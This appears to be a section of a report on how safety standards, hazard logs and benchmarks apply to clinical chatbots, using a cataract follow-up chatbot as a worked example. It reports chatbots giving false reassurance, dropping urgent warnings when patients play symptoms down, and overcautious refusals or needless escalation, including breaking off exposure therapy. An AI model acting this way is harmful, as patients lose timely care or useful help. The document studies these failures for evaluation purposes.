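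IEC 62366-1 covers usability, particularly use errors, which are user actions or omissions that lead to a result the maker did not intend or the user did not expect. For example, the cataract patient might not mention the flashes until after the summary, or might close the chat window before reading the advice. The standard treats use errors as part of normal use, so the maker can't dismiss them as the patient's fault. It provides methods for finding these errors and checking whether the interface prevents them, and the maker must use the results in the ISO 14971 process.

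Van Vroonhoven notes that it is difficult to predict which use errors people will make and how often. A tester can instruct a simulated patient to hold back a symptom and see how the chatbot responds, but the maker has to study real patients to find out how many of them do this.

### Machine-learning guidance that leaves out language models

In June 2026 ISO (2026) published the first edition of ISO/TS 24971-2, its guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The document does not cover devices that use large language models or generative AI, which excludes every clinical chatbot as defined here. Makers of these chatbots still have to manage risk and can follow ISO 14971 itself, but they have to work out for themselves how it applies to their technology.

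The scope of the exclusion is not entirely clear. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a commentary by a testing and consulting organisation, calls it "conceptually leaky" because language models meet the document's own definition of machine learning. NSF finds hybrid products hardest to classify, such as a device whose language model only sorts inputs into fixed categories. Their makers will have to decide whether the exclusion applies and justify that decision in the risk file.

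Chatbot makers could still borrow some of the guidance. The final draft, which ISO (2026) put to a vote in February, allows synthetic test data, including data created to simulate a patient. It also separates the criteria for accepting a model's performance from those for accepting a risk. A maker could require its chatbot to handle 99% of the retina conversations correctly, but would still have to decide whether errors in the remaining 1% pose an acceptable risk to patients. Under the draft, makers should set the performance criteria at the start of development, because test results might otherwise influence the criteria they choose.

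NSF points out that the published document raises questions such as sample size and how to detect worsening performance, but doesn't explain how to answer them. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds a similar gap in the FDA's discussion paper. Acceptance criteria should follow from the design inputs, which are the written requirements for what the product must do, but the FDA paper does not discuss how to write those requirements for generative AI. Without such guidance, two manufacturers could run the same benchmark on similar chatbots and set quite different pass marks.

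### England's two clinical-safety standards

DCB0129 applies to companies that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, GP practices and care providers that use them. Both require a risk-management process, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, reviews the risks and signs off the system. The manufacturer appoints its own officer, so this sign-off is not an independent audit.

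The DCB standards overlap with ISO 14971, but the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains why a product may need to meet both. ISO 14971 covers harm to patients, users and the environment, and its risk management file is mainly for manufacturers and regulators. DCB0129 covers only clinical risk to patients, and its documents are for the NHS.

Splitting the work between manufacturer and hospital makes particular sense for a chatbot. The manufacturer of the cataract chatbot can test whether it tells a patient with flashes to ring the urgent eye line, but only the hospital knows whether anyone answers that line on a Saturday night. If nobody does, the patient may lose her sight even though the chatbot did what the benchmark required.

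The legal force of the standards is less clear than NHS guidance for developers suggests. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* calls compliance "legally required". But its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions, which is a weaker duty. Newer legislation allows compliance with NHS standards to be made mandatory, including for IT suppliers since February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers. In practice, a company that ignored DCB0129 would struggle to sell to the NHS, because buyers routinely check for compliance.

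Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements, some suppliers must also submit their risk-management plan, hazard log and safety case report for central review, and NHS England's clinical safety group decides whether to authorise release. This review is closer to an audit than the manufacturer's own sign-off is.

The current versions, DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, date from 2018. NHS England began a review in December 2024 and held 11 focus groups in the first half of 2025. Participants wanted to keep the standards mandatory but thought the means of enforcing them were too weak, and every group named AI governance as a gap. NHS England also accepts that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI.

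NHS England then held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England asked whether the standards should still apply to medical devices, whether low-risk products should face fewer requirements, and whether the guidance should extend to AI. It plans to publish a summary of the responses with its proposed approach to revising the standards. The 2018 versions stay in force until it replaces them.

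### The parts of a safety case

The clinical safety case report sets out a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The idea is not peculiar to the NHS. IEC (2009) included an annex on safety cases in its technical report on software risk. A safety case has four parts:

- **Claim:** a statement that someone could dispute, such as "the chatbot is acceptably safe for routine follow-up of adults after cataract surgery at this clinic".
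- **Context:** the conditions under which the claim should hold, including the model version, the patients' language, the clinic's opening hours and the meaning of "acceptably safe".
- **Argument:** the reasoning that connects the evidence with the claim. It usually divides the main claim into smaller ones, for example that the team has found the serious hazards and that each control works.
- **Evidence:** the test reports, usability studies, clinical data and inspection records that support the smaller claims.

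In a safety case, a benchmark report is evidence for one of the smaller claims, that a particular control works. It supports the main claim only if the safety case also shows that the simulated patients resemble the clinic's patients, that the automated judge is reliable, and that the tested version is the one in use (premises 3, 4 and 6 of the argument for using benchmarks). Each of these claims needs its own evidence. If that evidence is missing, a reviewer can reject the benchmark report without disputing its figures.

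The usual weakness of a safety case is that the company selling the product writes it. The company has a strong incentive to collect evidence for its claim, so a reviewer has to look for evidence against it. Failed test conversations are useful for this if the company hands them over along with the successful ones.

### One row of a hazard log

A hazard log lists each hazard with its causes, its controls and the risk that remains. The table shows one row for the cataract chatbot, with each cell on its own line. The figures continue the invented example above, and the ratings use a sample scale from van Vroonhoven's paper.

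| Cell in the log | Entry for the cataract chatbot | Can a benchmark result fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot reassures patients who report a warning sign | Partly: failed conversations can reveal a hazard that the team missed |
| Possible cause | The patient mentions flashes after the summary, and the chatbot treats the follow-up as finished | Partly: transcripts can show the pattern |
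| Hazardous situation | A patient with a detaching retina reads that her symptoms are normal | No |
| Harm | Permanent loss of sight in one eye | No |
| Severity | Critical | No: this is a clinical judgement |
| Initial probability | Occasional (3 in 100,000 patients) | Only the chatbot's failure rate, 1 in 20 |
| Risk control | A separate program detects warning signs, tells the patient to ring the urgent eye line and alerts a nurse | No: this is a design decision |
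| Verification that the control is in place | Engineers confirm that the released version contains the program | No: this needs inspection of the product |
| Verification that the control works | The correct instructions appeared in 398 of 400 test conversations | Yes, but only for the instructions and not for the nurse's response |
| Residual probability | Remote (3 in 1,000,000 patients) | Only the new failure rate, 1 in 200 |
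| Acceptability | Acceptable under the plan's criteria, if the clinic checks every month for missed detachments | No: the maker decides, and the clinical safety officer reviews the decision |

The program cuts the failure rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200, so the estimated probability of harm also falls to a tenth. This holds only if the program misses warning signs from real patients as rarely as it did in the tests, and if the clinic's figures are right. The clinic would have to get those figures from its records, by counting the patients who had a detached retina after surgery and checking how long each waited for treatment.

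The entry for initial probability can also mislead. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by the clinical-safety consultancy Safehand, reports that people interpret the NHS template's columns for initial risk and existing controls in very different ways. In this example, the initial figure describes an actual earlier version of the chatbot that lacked the detection program. If the program had been part of the design from the start, van Vroonhoven would advise estimating the risk only with the program included. He discourages estimates for a theoretical product without its built-in safeguards. Such an estimate could make an ordinary safeguard look like a tenfold improvement.

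Lim and colleagues describe their approach as aligned with ISO 14971, which is fair as a description of their method, since they used established safety-engineering techniques (SACE and SHARD) to derive hazardous scenarios from a chatbot's expected behaviour. But ISO 14971 does not prescribe any particular test, so a chatbot cannot satisfy the standard by passing theirs. Their judge also marks each conversation only as pass or fail, so an overall pass rate counts a needless ambulance call the same as false reassurance about a detaching retina. These harms differ in severity and belong in separate rows of the hazard log, so the maker needs a separate test result for each.

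## How a hazard-based benchmark is built and what it covers

Premise 2 is that a benchmark's scenarios cover the hazards that matter. MATRIX is a good benchmark to examine because Lim and colleagues publish their full list of hazards, the prompts, and each model's scores.

### From safety engineering to a list of failures

MATRIX draws on Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), an engineering method for showing that an autonomous machine is safe in the surroundings where it will operate. Engineers have used methods of this kind for ships, cars and aircraft. Lim and colleagues applied three of SACE's principles to conversations.

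The team first described the chatbot's surroundings, which are mainly the things patients say, just as a car's are roads, weather and traffic. They used clinical knowledge, earlier deployments and unusual cases to sort patients' remarks into 17 input types. These include answering the question, chatting about the weather, asking whether they are talking to a human, and mentioning a warning sign.

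The team then wrote down how a safe chatbot would respond to each type, which gave 28 expected behaviours. For example, after advising our cataract patient about her flashing lights, the chatbot should carry on asking about her other symptoms.

Finally, the team used SHARD to look for ways each expected behaviour could go wrong. SHARD is a variant of failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a system piece by piece and ask how each piece could fail and what would follow. SHARD prompts these questions with keywords, usually omission, commission, early, late and wrong value.

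The keywords describe ways the chatbot could fail when advising our cataract patient about her flashing lights. Under "omission", it never tells her what to do. Under "commission", it adds a speculative diagnosis or promises something it can't deliver. Under "wrong value", it sends her to an ambulance crew instead of an eye clinic. The MATRIX list includes these three failures. It doesn't include the failure under "late", where the chatbot gives the right advice only at the end of a long call, when she may already have hung up. The paper prints the final list without the keyword analysis behind it, so an outsider can't tell whether the team considered late advice and rejected it or never thought of it.

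In workshops, AI developers, a clinician and a safety practitioner refined the results into 40 "hazardous scenarios". The name is confusing because each one describes something the chatbot does wrong, which is closer to a hazard in the ISO sense than to a hazardous situation. "Listed failure" is a clearer name. The list also seems to contain a copying error. The two failures under small talk are identical to the two under garbled speech, so the small talk entry omits the obvious danger that the chatbot never gets back to its medical questions.

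### One conversation from script to verdict

In one of the 17 input types, which closely matches our cataract patient, the patient disagrees with the chatbot's summary and changes an answer to something more worrying. Lim and colleagues put that description into the instructions for the language model that simulates the patient, along with directions to sound moderately anxious, keep answers short, avoid medical terms and say "um" now and then.

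The model under test gets a longer prompt that lists the symptoms to ask about, the follow-up questions for each, and the emergencies relevant to this kind of call, with the advice to give. The model must ask about one symptom at a time, finish with a summary, and never pretend to be human. The two models then take turns until the patient confirms that the summary is right.

The automated judge, which the team had already compared with clinicians, receives the transcript along with the expected behaviours and the listed failures. For this input type, the failures are overriding the patient's correction, leaving the old answer in the new summary, and refusing to let her make a correction. The judge outputs its reasoning and a single verdict. Any one failure fails the whole conversation, and the judge's prompt includes an instruction to lean towards finding a hazard when in doubt.

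Suppose the chatbot thanks the patient, adds flashing lights and floaters to the summary, reads it back correctly and ends the call. It has committed none of the three failures. If the judge sees only the list for this input type, as the description of the method suggests, the conversation should pass, even though the patient's retina may be detaching and she has received no advice. A judge using the emergency list would catch the omission, but that list belongs to a different input type with its own test conversations, and real patients can give more than one type of input at once. A maker could fix this with little extra work by having the judge check every conversation against the emergency list as well.

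### What five models scored

Lim and colleagues tested five models on 14 input types in each of 10 clinical uses, running each combination three times, for 420 conversations per model and 2,100 in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 69% of its conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, GPT-4o 61%, Llama-3-70B 47% and Llama-3-8B 20%. Pass rates also varied widely between input types, as this selection shows.

| What the patient does | Average pass rate of the five models | Best model |
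|---|---|---|
| Reports an emergency that belongs to this follow-up | 18% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30% |
| Reports an unrelated emergency | 33% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60% |
| Reports a symptom that needs further questions | 41% | GPT-4o, 60% |
| Corrects the summary to something more worrying | 44% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% |
| Corrects the summary to something less worrying | 69% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 87% |
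| Raises an inappropriate topic, such as politics | 72% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 93% |
| Leaves a question unanswered | 73% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87% |

A model could recognise an emergency and still fail for another reason, such as guessing at a diagnosis, so the alarming figure of 18% is not the share of emergencies that the models noticed. For unrelated emergencies, a model could even fail by following its instructions. The prompt includes an instruction to ask the patient "to contact the emergency services", but the judge's list gives telling her to call an ambulance as an example of ungrounded advice. The paper doesn't break down the failures by type, so readers can't work out from it how many patients in these conversations would have gone without help.

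The overall score, by contrast, can make a dangerous model look good. Emergencies account for two of the 14 input types, or 60 of each model's 420 conversations. A model that mishandled every emergency and handled everything else perfectly would score 86%, well above the best model in the run.

The two rows about corrections matter most for our patient. On average, the models handled reassuring corrections much better than worrying ones. Llama-3-70B has the widest gap, with 77% for reassuring corrections and 20% for worrying ones. Part of the gap may come from the marking, since the lists of failures for the two kinds of correction differ slightly.

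Newer models have replaced all five, so these scores are more useful for judging the benchmark than the chatbots patients use now. *When Patients Cut In* (Ellis, Hazel and colleagues, 2026), also from Ufonia, is the closest thing to a later run. It used judges modelled on those in MATRIX to test GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. It covered a single hazard rather than the original list. The hazard is that a patient interrupts a voice assistant and never hears the rest of what it was going to tell her.

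In Ellis and colleagues' hardest test, the simulated patient asked about sensitivity to light after cataract surgery and changed the subject halfway through the answer. Each of the four models then left out required advice in all 30 of its conversations. Without the interruption, three of the models never failed and Llama failed four times. This was a deliberately bad case, and such interruptions made up only 3 of the 27 overlaps the researchers found in recordings of real calls. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, because a voice assistant has to start answering within about a second.

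### What other benchmarks treat as a hazard

Other teams start from different ideas of what can go wrong. OpenAI's HealthBench scores answers against criteria that doctors wrote. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CSEDB, which weights clinical errors by severity. *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2025), later renamed MedRiskEval, checks whether replies break a set of safety policies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests for replies that make a particular user's condition worse.

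| Benchmark | What counts as a hazard | What the model faces | How the scoring works |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATRIX | A departure from expected behaviour during a clinical call | A whole conversation with a simulated patient | One listed failure fails the conversation |
| HealthBench | No separate list of hazards | The next reply in a fixed conversation | Points for meeting doctors' criteria |
| CSEDB | One of 17 kinds of clinical error | A single written question | Marks weighted from 1 to 5 by severity |
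| MedRiskEval | A breach of one of five policies | A single question from a patient | Harmfulness from 1 to 5 |
| Mental-health audit | A reply that feeds the user's vulnerability | Up to ten exchanges with a simulated user | 13 kinds of risk, each scored from 1 to 10 |

HealthBench is by far the largest. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists safety and appropriate escalation among the qualities it measures, along with accuracy, completeness and communication. Lim and colleagues object that HealthBench doesn't define the ways a conversation can fail, which seems a fair objection if the aim is to fill in a hazard log. A reply to our patient could lose points for not sending her to an eye clinic but regain many of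 them by explaining floaters clearly and completely.

A HealthBench score also depends heavily on which part of the benchmark it comes from. In OpenAI's published figures for models it has since replaced, o3 scored 59.8% on the full set, 31.6% on a subset of hard conversations and 92.8% on criteria that at least two physicians had validated. GPT-4o scored zero on the hard subset and 88.7% on the validated criteria, and a maker could truthfully quote either figure.

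Its successor, HealthBench Professional, is for chatbots that serve clinicians. *MDIA* (2026) describes how OpenAI reduced 15,079 conversations with clinicians to 525 tasks, some of them deliberately adversarial. The best score in OpenAI's own results was 0.590 out of 1. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the scoring now adjusts for length because longer or shorter answers can influence automated marking. The benchmark gives the maker of a cataract chatbot little information about frightened patients.

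MATRIX counts every failure equally, a weakness that CSEDB addresses by giving more serious failures more weight. Missing a life-threatening symptom has a weight of 5, and a reversible error has a weight of 1. Wang and colleagues asked a panel of seven clinical experts to agree on 30 measures, 17 for safety and 13 for effectiveness. Thirty-two specialists then developed and revised 2,069 questions. Six models averaged 54.7% on safety and 62.3% on effectiveness, and scored 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios than in ordinary ones. MedGPT, which scored highest, comes from a company that employs some of the benchmark's authors.

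Because CSEDB scores safety and effectiveness separately, a chatbot that reassured our patient could lose effectiveness marks and keep a perfect safety score. A detached retina threatens sight rather than life, and CSEDB's measure for spotting complications after surgery counts towards effectiveness, with a weight of 3.

Wang and colleagues also had each model answer 60 of the questions ten times and looked at the worst of the ten answers. On this measure, MedGPT's score fell by about a third, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each patient gets only one answer, which may be much worse than the model's average.

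The mental-health audit differs most from a fixed list of bad replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810. The team told the simulated users to steer the chatbot towards a failure, so the results do not estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

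Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, which a single-question test can't detect. It was also worse with vulnerable users than with healthy users who wanted the same things. On a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 and the next best model, GPT-5, 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. Risk was highest where ordinary supportive behaviour, such as warmth or agreement, reinforced the user's problem. If that is right, a list of bad replies can't be complete, because the same reply may help one person and harm another. Despite its title, this work is a benchmark, not an audit, by the definitions set out earlier.

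### Harm from too much caution

A chatbot that refused to answer anything would get the best possible score on Corbeil and colleagues' patient questions. Their scale gives 1 to a strict refusal and 2 to a limited reply with warnings, and both count as safe. One question asks whether to stop taking insulin when blood sugar is low. Low blood sugar can be dangerous within minutes, so a refusal could leave that person worse off than a plain answer would. The team separately checks whether models refuse harmless requests, but with general prompts instead of medical ones.

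Triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care, shows why a benchmark has to count unnecessary escalation as well as missed emergencies. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health under-escalated 51.6% of clear emergencies and over-escalated 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. A benchmark made up only of emergencies would have missed the over-escalation, and a developer could raise a chatbot's score on such a benchmark by making it send more people to hospital. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-escalate more.

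The burden of unnecessary urgent referrals depends on how many patients have nothing seriously wrong. In the invented clinic described earlier, 20 patients a year report signs of a detaching retina. Suppose another 1,000 mention the sore or gritty feeling that is common after surgery. A chatbot that sent both groups to the urgent clinic would pass every emergency test, but it would send 50 people there needlessly for each one with signs of a detachment.

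MATRIX does better than most benchmarks on this point because it penalises unjustified ambulance calls and needless questions. But none of its 17 input types is a harmless symptom that sounds alarming, and no listed failure covers sending a patient with such a symptom to urgent care. Pairing each emergency with a harmless lookalike and reporting the two pass rates separately would fix this.

A pass-or-fail score can also hide under-escalation. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage for Nigerian primary care, found that Llama 3.1 8B never sent an emergency patient home, so it looked completely safe under the benchmark's earlier scoring. Stricter scoring showed that it had told 77 of 100 emergency patients to seek care within a day instead of immediately. A lenient test might likewise pass a chatbot that told our patient to "see your optician this week", even though she could lose the eye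 by waiting.

Caution can undermine psychotherapy. In prolonged exposure therapy, people with post-traumatic stress disorder describe the traumatic memory in detail, and the therapist lets them feel the distress so that it weakens. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from this therapy. The models broke off the exercise to calm the patient, offered false reassurance and inserted crisis-line details. They scored between 0.91 and 1.00 for acknowledging what the patient had said, but in the most severe scenarios three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness.

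Other language models gave those scores, and no patients took part, so the study shows a departure from the treatment protocol but does not show that anyone was injured. *Position* (2025) similarly argues that overcautious health answers can harm people with OCD or anxiety. Crisis-line details are the right response to many people who write to a general chatbot about suicide, but the wrong one during a supervised exposure exercise. Whether a benchmark should count them as a hazard therefore depends on the product's intended purpose.

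### How anyone could know that a list is complete

MATRIX doesn't fully meet premise 2, even for the kind of calls it was designed for. Its run covered between 31 and 34 of the 40 listed failures. The 14 scenarios in the run are input types, each with its own list of failures, so counting them as 14 of the 40 understates the coverage. The exact number of failures covered is uncertain because the paper gives 14 input types in its text, implies 15 in a table and shows 13 in its chart of results.

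Lim and colleagues left out both input types in which patients ask clinical questions, because the answers depend so much on how a developer builds the product. This makes sense when comparing foundation models, but a developer can't leave out the same questions, since patients will ask when they can drive or whether to stop their eye drops. The ten clinical uses were mostly routine, high-volume work. The team names emergency medicine, psychiatry and greater cultural and linguistic diversity as areas for later research.

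No test can show that a list of hazards is complete, because a test only covers hazards that somebody has already imagined. It is easier to show that something is missing. MATRIX's 17 input types include patients whose sentences break off, but not patients who talk over the chatbot. Ellis and colleagues reviewed 35 recordings of real cataract follow-up calls and found that in 20 of them the patient and the chatbot talked at once during a safety-critical part of the conversation. The hazard was common and fairly obvious in hindsight, and it arose in the service that MATRIX's designers knew best.

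Comparing MATRIX with another list of risks shows a further gap. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) used a Delphi process, in which experts answer in rounds until they largely agree, to identify 21 clinical risks for chatbots that deal with outpatients. One of the six domains in its list includes medication safety. MATRIX has no separate entry for medication errors, although one of its ten clinical uses is checking whether patients take their bone medicine correctly.

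Software engineers sometimes borrow a method biologists use to count fish to estimate how many faults an inspection has missed. Two teams search separately, and the more their results overlap, the fewer faults they are likely to have missed. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards, another lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first team found two thirds of the second team's hazards, so it probably found about two thirds of all hazards, which puts the total at 60. Together the teams have listed 50, which leaves about ten that neither found. The estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to think of. In practice, both teams would miss the unusual ones, so the true total is probably higher.

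Sampling also creates gaps. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues wrote 1,500 difficult scenarios and tested eleven models on a random sample of 690. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario. A different sample might have left out that scenario, and the model would then have looked nearly flawless. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites evidence that generating a broader range of tests reveals more unsafe behaviour than a fixed benchmark does.

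Safety engineers don't usually claim that their lists of hazards are complete. They argue that a systematic method misses less than a brainstorm, that people with different knowledge should take part, and that monitoring after release will find much of what remains. Lim and colleagues also rely on monitoring to deal with "residual uncertainty". This is reasonable, and it worked in the case of interruptions, where a company listened to its own calls, found a hazard and wrote a test for it. But the company could only do so because patients were already using the product. How reassuring this approach is depends on how bad the undiscovered hazards might be and whether anyone is monitoring for them.

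The MATRIX workshops look limited by this standard, with only one clinician for ten clinical uses. A maker shouldn't substitute such a list for its own hazard analysis. It can mark which hazards in its own log have a matching test scenario and publish those that don't. For the cataract chatbot, the unmatched hazards would include correct advice reaching a patient too late and a patient talking over the chatbot.

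## Whether simulated patients can stand in for real ones

Premise 3 is that simulated patients bring out the same behaviour in chatbots as real patients would. MATRIX's pass rates depend on both the chatbots and PatBot, the language model that plays the patients.

A simulated patient can follow its script, seem realistic to a reader, or provoke the same chatbot failures as real patients, and it can do any of these without the others. For example, a simulated cataract patient may follow her script by mentioning flashing lights right after the summary, and may seem realistic because she hesitates and says "um". But if she describes the flashes much more clearly than a real patient would, a chatbot that would miss a real patient's vague remark can still pass the test.

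Premise 3 depends only on whether simulated patients provoke the right failures in the chatbot. The script matters indirectly, because a simulated patient who never mentions the flashes can't test how the chatbot responds to them. To find out whether simulated patients provoke the right failures, researchers have to test the same chatbot with real people and with simulated patients and compare the results.

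Most published checks don't establish whether simulated patients can stand in for real ones. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI for online consultations, measures whether the simulated patient's replies agree with the case record and whether the patient raises every planned point. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* relies on an earlier check of more than 500 conversations, in which clinicians found the simulated patients highly consistent with their source cases. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) goes a little further. Two senior physicians reviewed 32 conversations and judged that a real patient could plausibly have said 93.8% of the simulated patient's lines, but this doesn't show that real patients usually talk that way.

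Following a script and sounding natural can conflict. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, prompted general-purpose models to play users. The models usually stuck to the task, but even the most natural, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed a naturalness test in only 10.2% of conversations. A conversation passed if at least one of three programs that distinguish human from machine writing classified it as human-written. A model the team trained specifically to play users passed in 71.8% of conversations.

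### How Lim and colleagues tested PatBot

Lim and colleagues chose the model behind PatBot in stages. A human factors researcher first checked whether each candidate kept to its script in conversations about cataract recovery and bone medicine. The team tried each model at three settings of temperature, which controls how much its wording varies between runs.

| Model playing the patient | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.9 |
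|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 86% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 71% |

The percentages are consistent with 14 conversations per setting, so 93% would mean that one conversation departed from the script. Most of the differences are therefore too small to mean much.

The same researcher then ranked transcripts from the four settings with perfect scores, from most to least realistic. Lim and colleagues report 28 transcripts in total, but judging by their rank totals, there seem to have been 28 for each of the two clinical uses. Llama at temperature 0.1 ranked best for both uses. Nobody else ranked the transcripts, so it is unknown whether another reader would have agreed.

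One convincing transcript is evidently a poor guide to how a simulator behaves in general. The exchange that resembles our cataract patient's came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet at temperature 0.9. The researcher chose it as a realistic example, yet that combination of model and temperature ranked last for both uses. In another conversation it produced, the simulated patient demanded help with a shopping list and told the chatbot, "I command you to stop asking me questions".

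Finally, in a two-hour workshop, 13 members of the public compared four pairs of transcripts without knowing where they came from. Each pair contained one conversation between PatBot and an AI agent and one real conversation between a clinician and a patient about bone health. In three of the four pairs, most participants found the AI conversation more realistic.

Because the other transcripts were real, readers who prefer PatBot's imitation can't be relied on to judge how closely it matches real patients. The comparison also changed both speakers at once, so participants may have been reacting to the clinician's lines as much as to the patient's. People may also speak differently to a clinician than to a chatbot. *VERA-MH* (2026), a mental-health benchmark, includes a similar warning that clinicians rating realism may be comparing simulated chats with therapy sessions, although people are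 usually much more direct with chatbots.

Some participants explained their choices by saying that short, direct answers were realistic, while others said they expected a real patient to be less precise. Lim and colleagues conclude that no universal standard for a realistic patient exists, and that this validates their approach of simulating varied patients.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because thirteen readers disagreeing about what seems realistic is evidence about readers, not about how patients vary. Simulating varied patients is still a good idea because patients do differ, but the simulated patients have to differ in the ways that make chatbots fail. Twenty patients with different moods would add little if they all described their symptoms clearly. The team then had one model play every patient at the lowest temperature, so most of the variety had to come from the written instructions.

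### Three chatbots already in use

Designers can make simulated patients more realistic by starting from real conversations. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) did this for three WhatsApp health chatbots. One supports teachers and parents of children with hearing problems in South Africa, one coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, including during pregnancy, and one screens people in India for a lung rehabilitation programme.

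The local experts who run the chatbots compared the simulated users with samples of earlier conversations and asked for changes until they found the simulations representative. They also defined what counted as a safe answer in each service. The simulated users mixed Hindi or Swahili with English, misspelled the names of medicines, and raised concerns about the cost of care. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the users and also judged the conversations. The team ran 37 scenarios in South Africa, up to 55 in Kenya and 43 in India, with nearly 6,000 conversational turns in all, and tested each chatbot on two underlying language models.

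The main failure was that the chatbots recognised an emergency but withdrew their warning when the user played it down. In one Kenyan test, a woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, and the chatbot correctly treated this as urgent. She then said that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot replied that this "can be normal" and dropped its advice to seek care. At first, the Kenyan chatbot kept its warning in only two of nine such scenarios. After the team changed the chatbot's prompts and software, it kept the warning in all nine.

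Some failures came from the software around the language model. In one conversation, the chatbot warned a woman about high blood pressure after childbirth, and her polite reply ended the session. Mittal and colleagues could catch this because their simulated users wrote to the chatbot's actual WhatsApp number, and they would have missed it if they had tested only the language model.

The improvements are harder to interpret because the team added scenarios between rounds, so the scores don't come from a fixed test. In the first three rounds in Kenya, the chatbot also carried its memory from one simulated user to the next, and it once addressed a farmer as a new mother. The authors come from UserTrace, which developed SIM-UT, and from organisations that run or host the chatbots.

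Mittal and colleagues report no comparison with failures in real conversations. The local experts' approval is another judgement of realism, though better informed than the MATRIX workshop's. The designers also had to instruct the simulated users to play down their symptoms, because language models tend to be too cooperative when simulating users. The tests therefore show that the chatbots could back down, but not how often they did so with real patients. The operators could find out by searching their records for urgent warnings that users disputed.

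### The same system with real and simulated people

Direct comparisons of simulated and real patients are rare in health care. The clearest is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which found that three models did better with simulated patients than with people, and that the simulated results only weakly predicted the human ones. Research on customer service gives more detail about why this might happen.

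Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people act as airline or shop customers and use an AI agent for a task such as booking a flight. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Testing with that simulator alone would have put the agent's failure rate at 22.2%, when it was 36.4% with people.

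The simulated customers gave more details up front than people did, were politer and complained less. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Zhou and colleagues tried to fix such differences in one simulator by describing them in its prompt. Some of its habits became more human, but it resembled people less overall. They caution that their results may not extend to clinical conversations.

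Simulated scores can be too low or too high, so a maker can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) selected retail tasks according to how often an agent had completed them with a simulated customer. On tasks where it had never succeeded, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, its success rate with people was 39.0%. These differences may come partly from the method, since the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each. In a separate test, changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

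The simulated customers also matched some groups less closely than others. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. In the second group, the agent succeeded only 33.4% of the time with people aged 55 or over, though there were just 22 of them. These differences matter for a cataract clinic because most of its patients are older and many may not speak the standard dialect.

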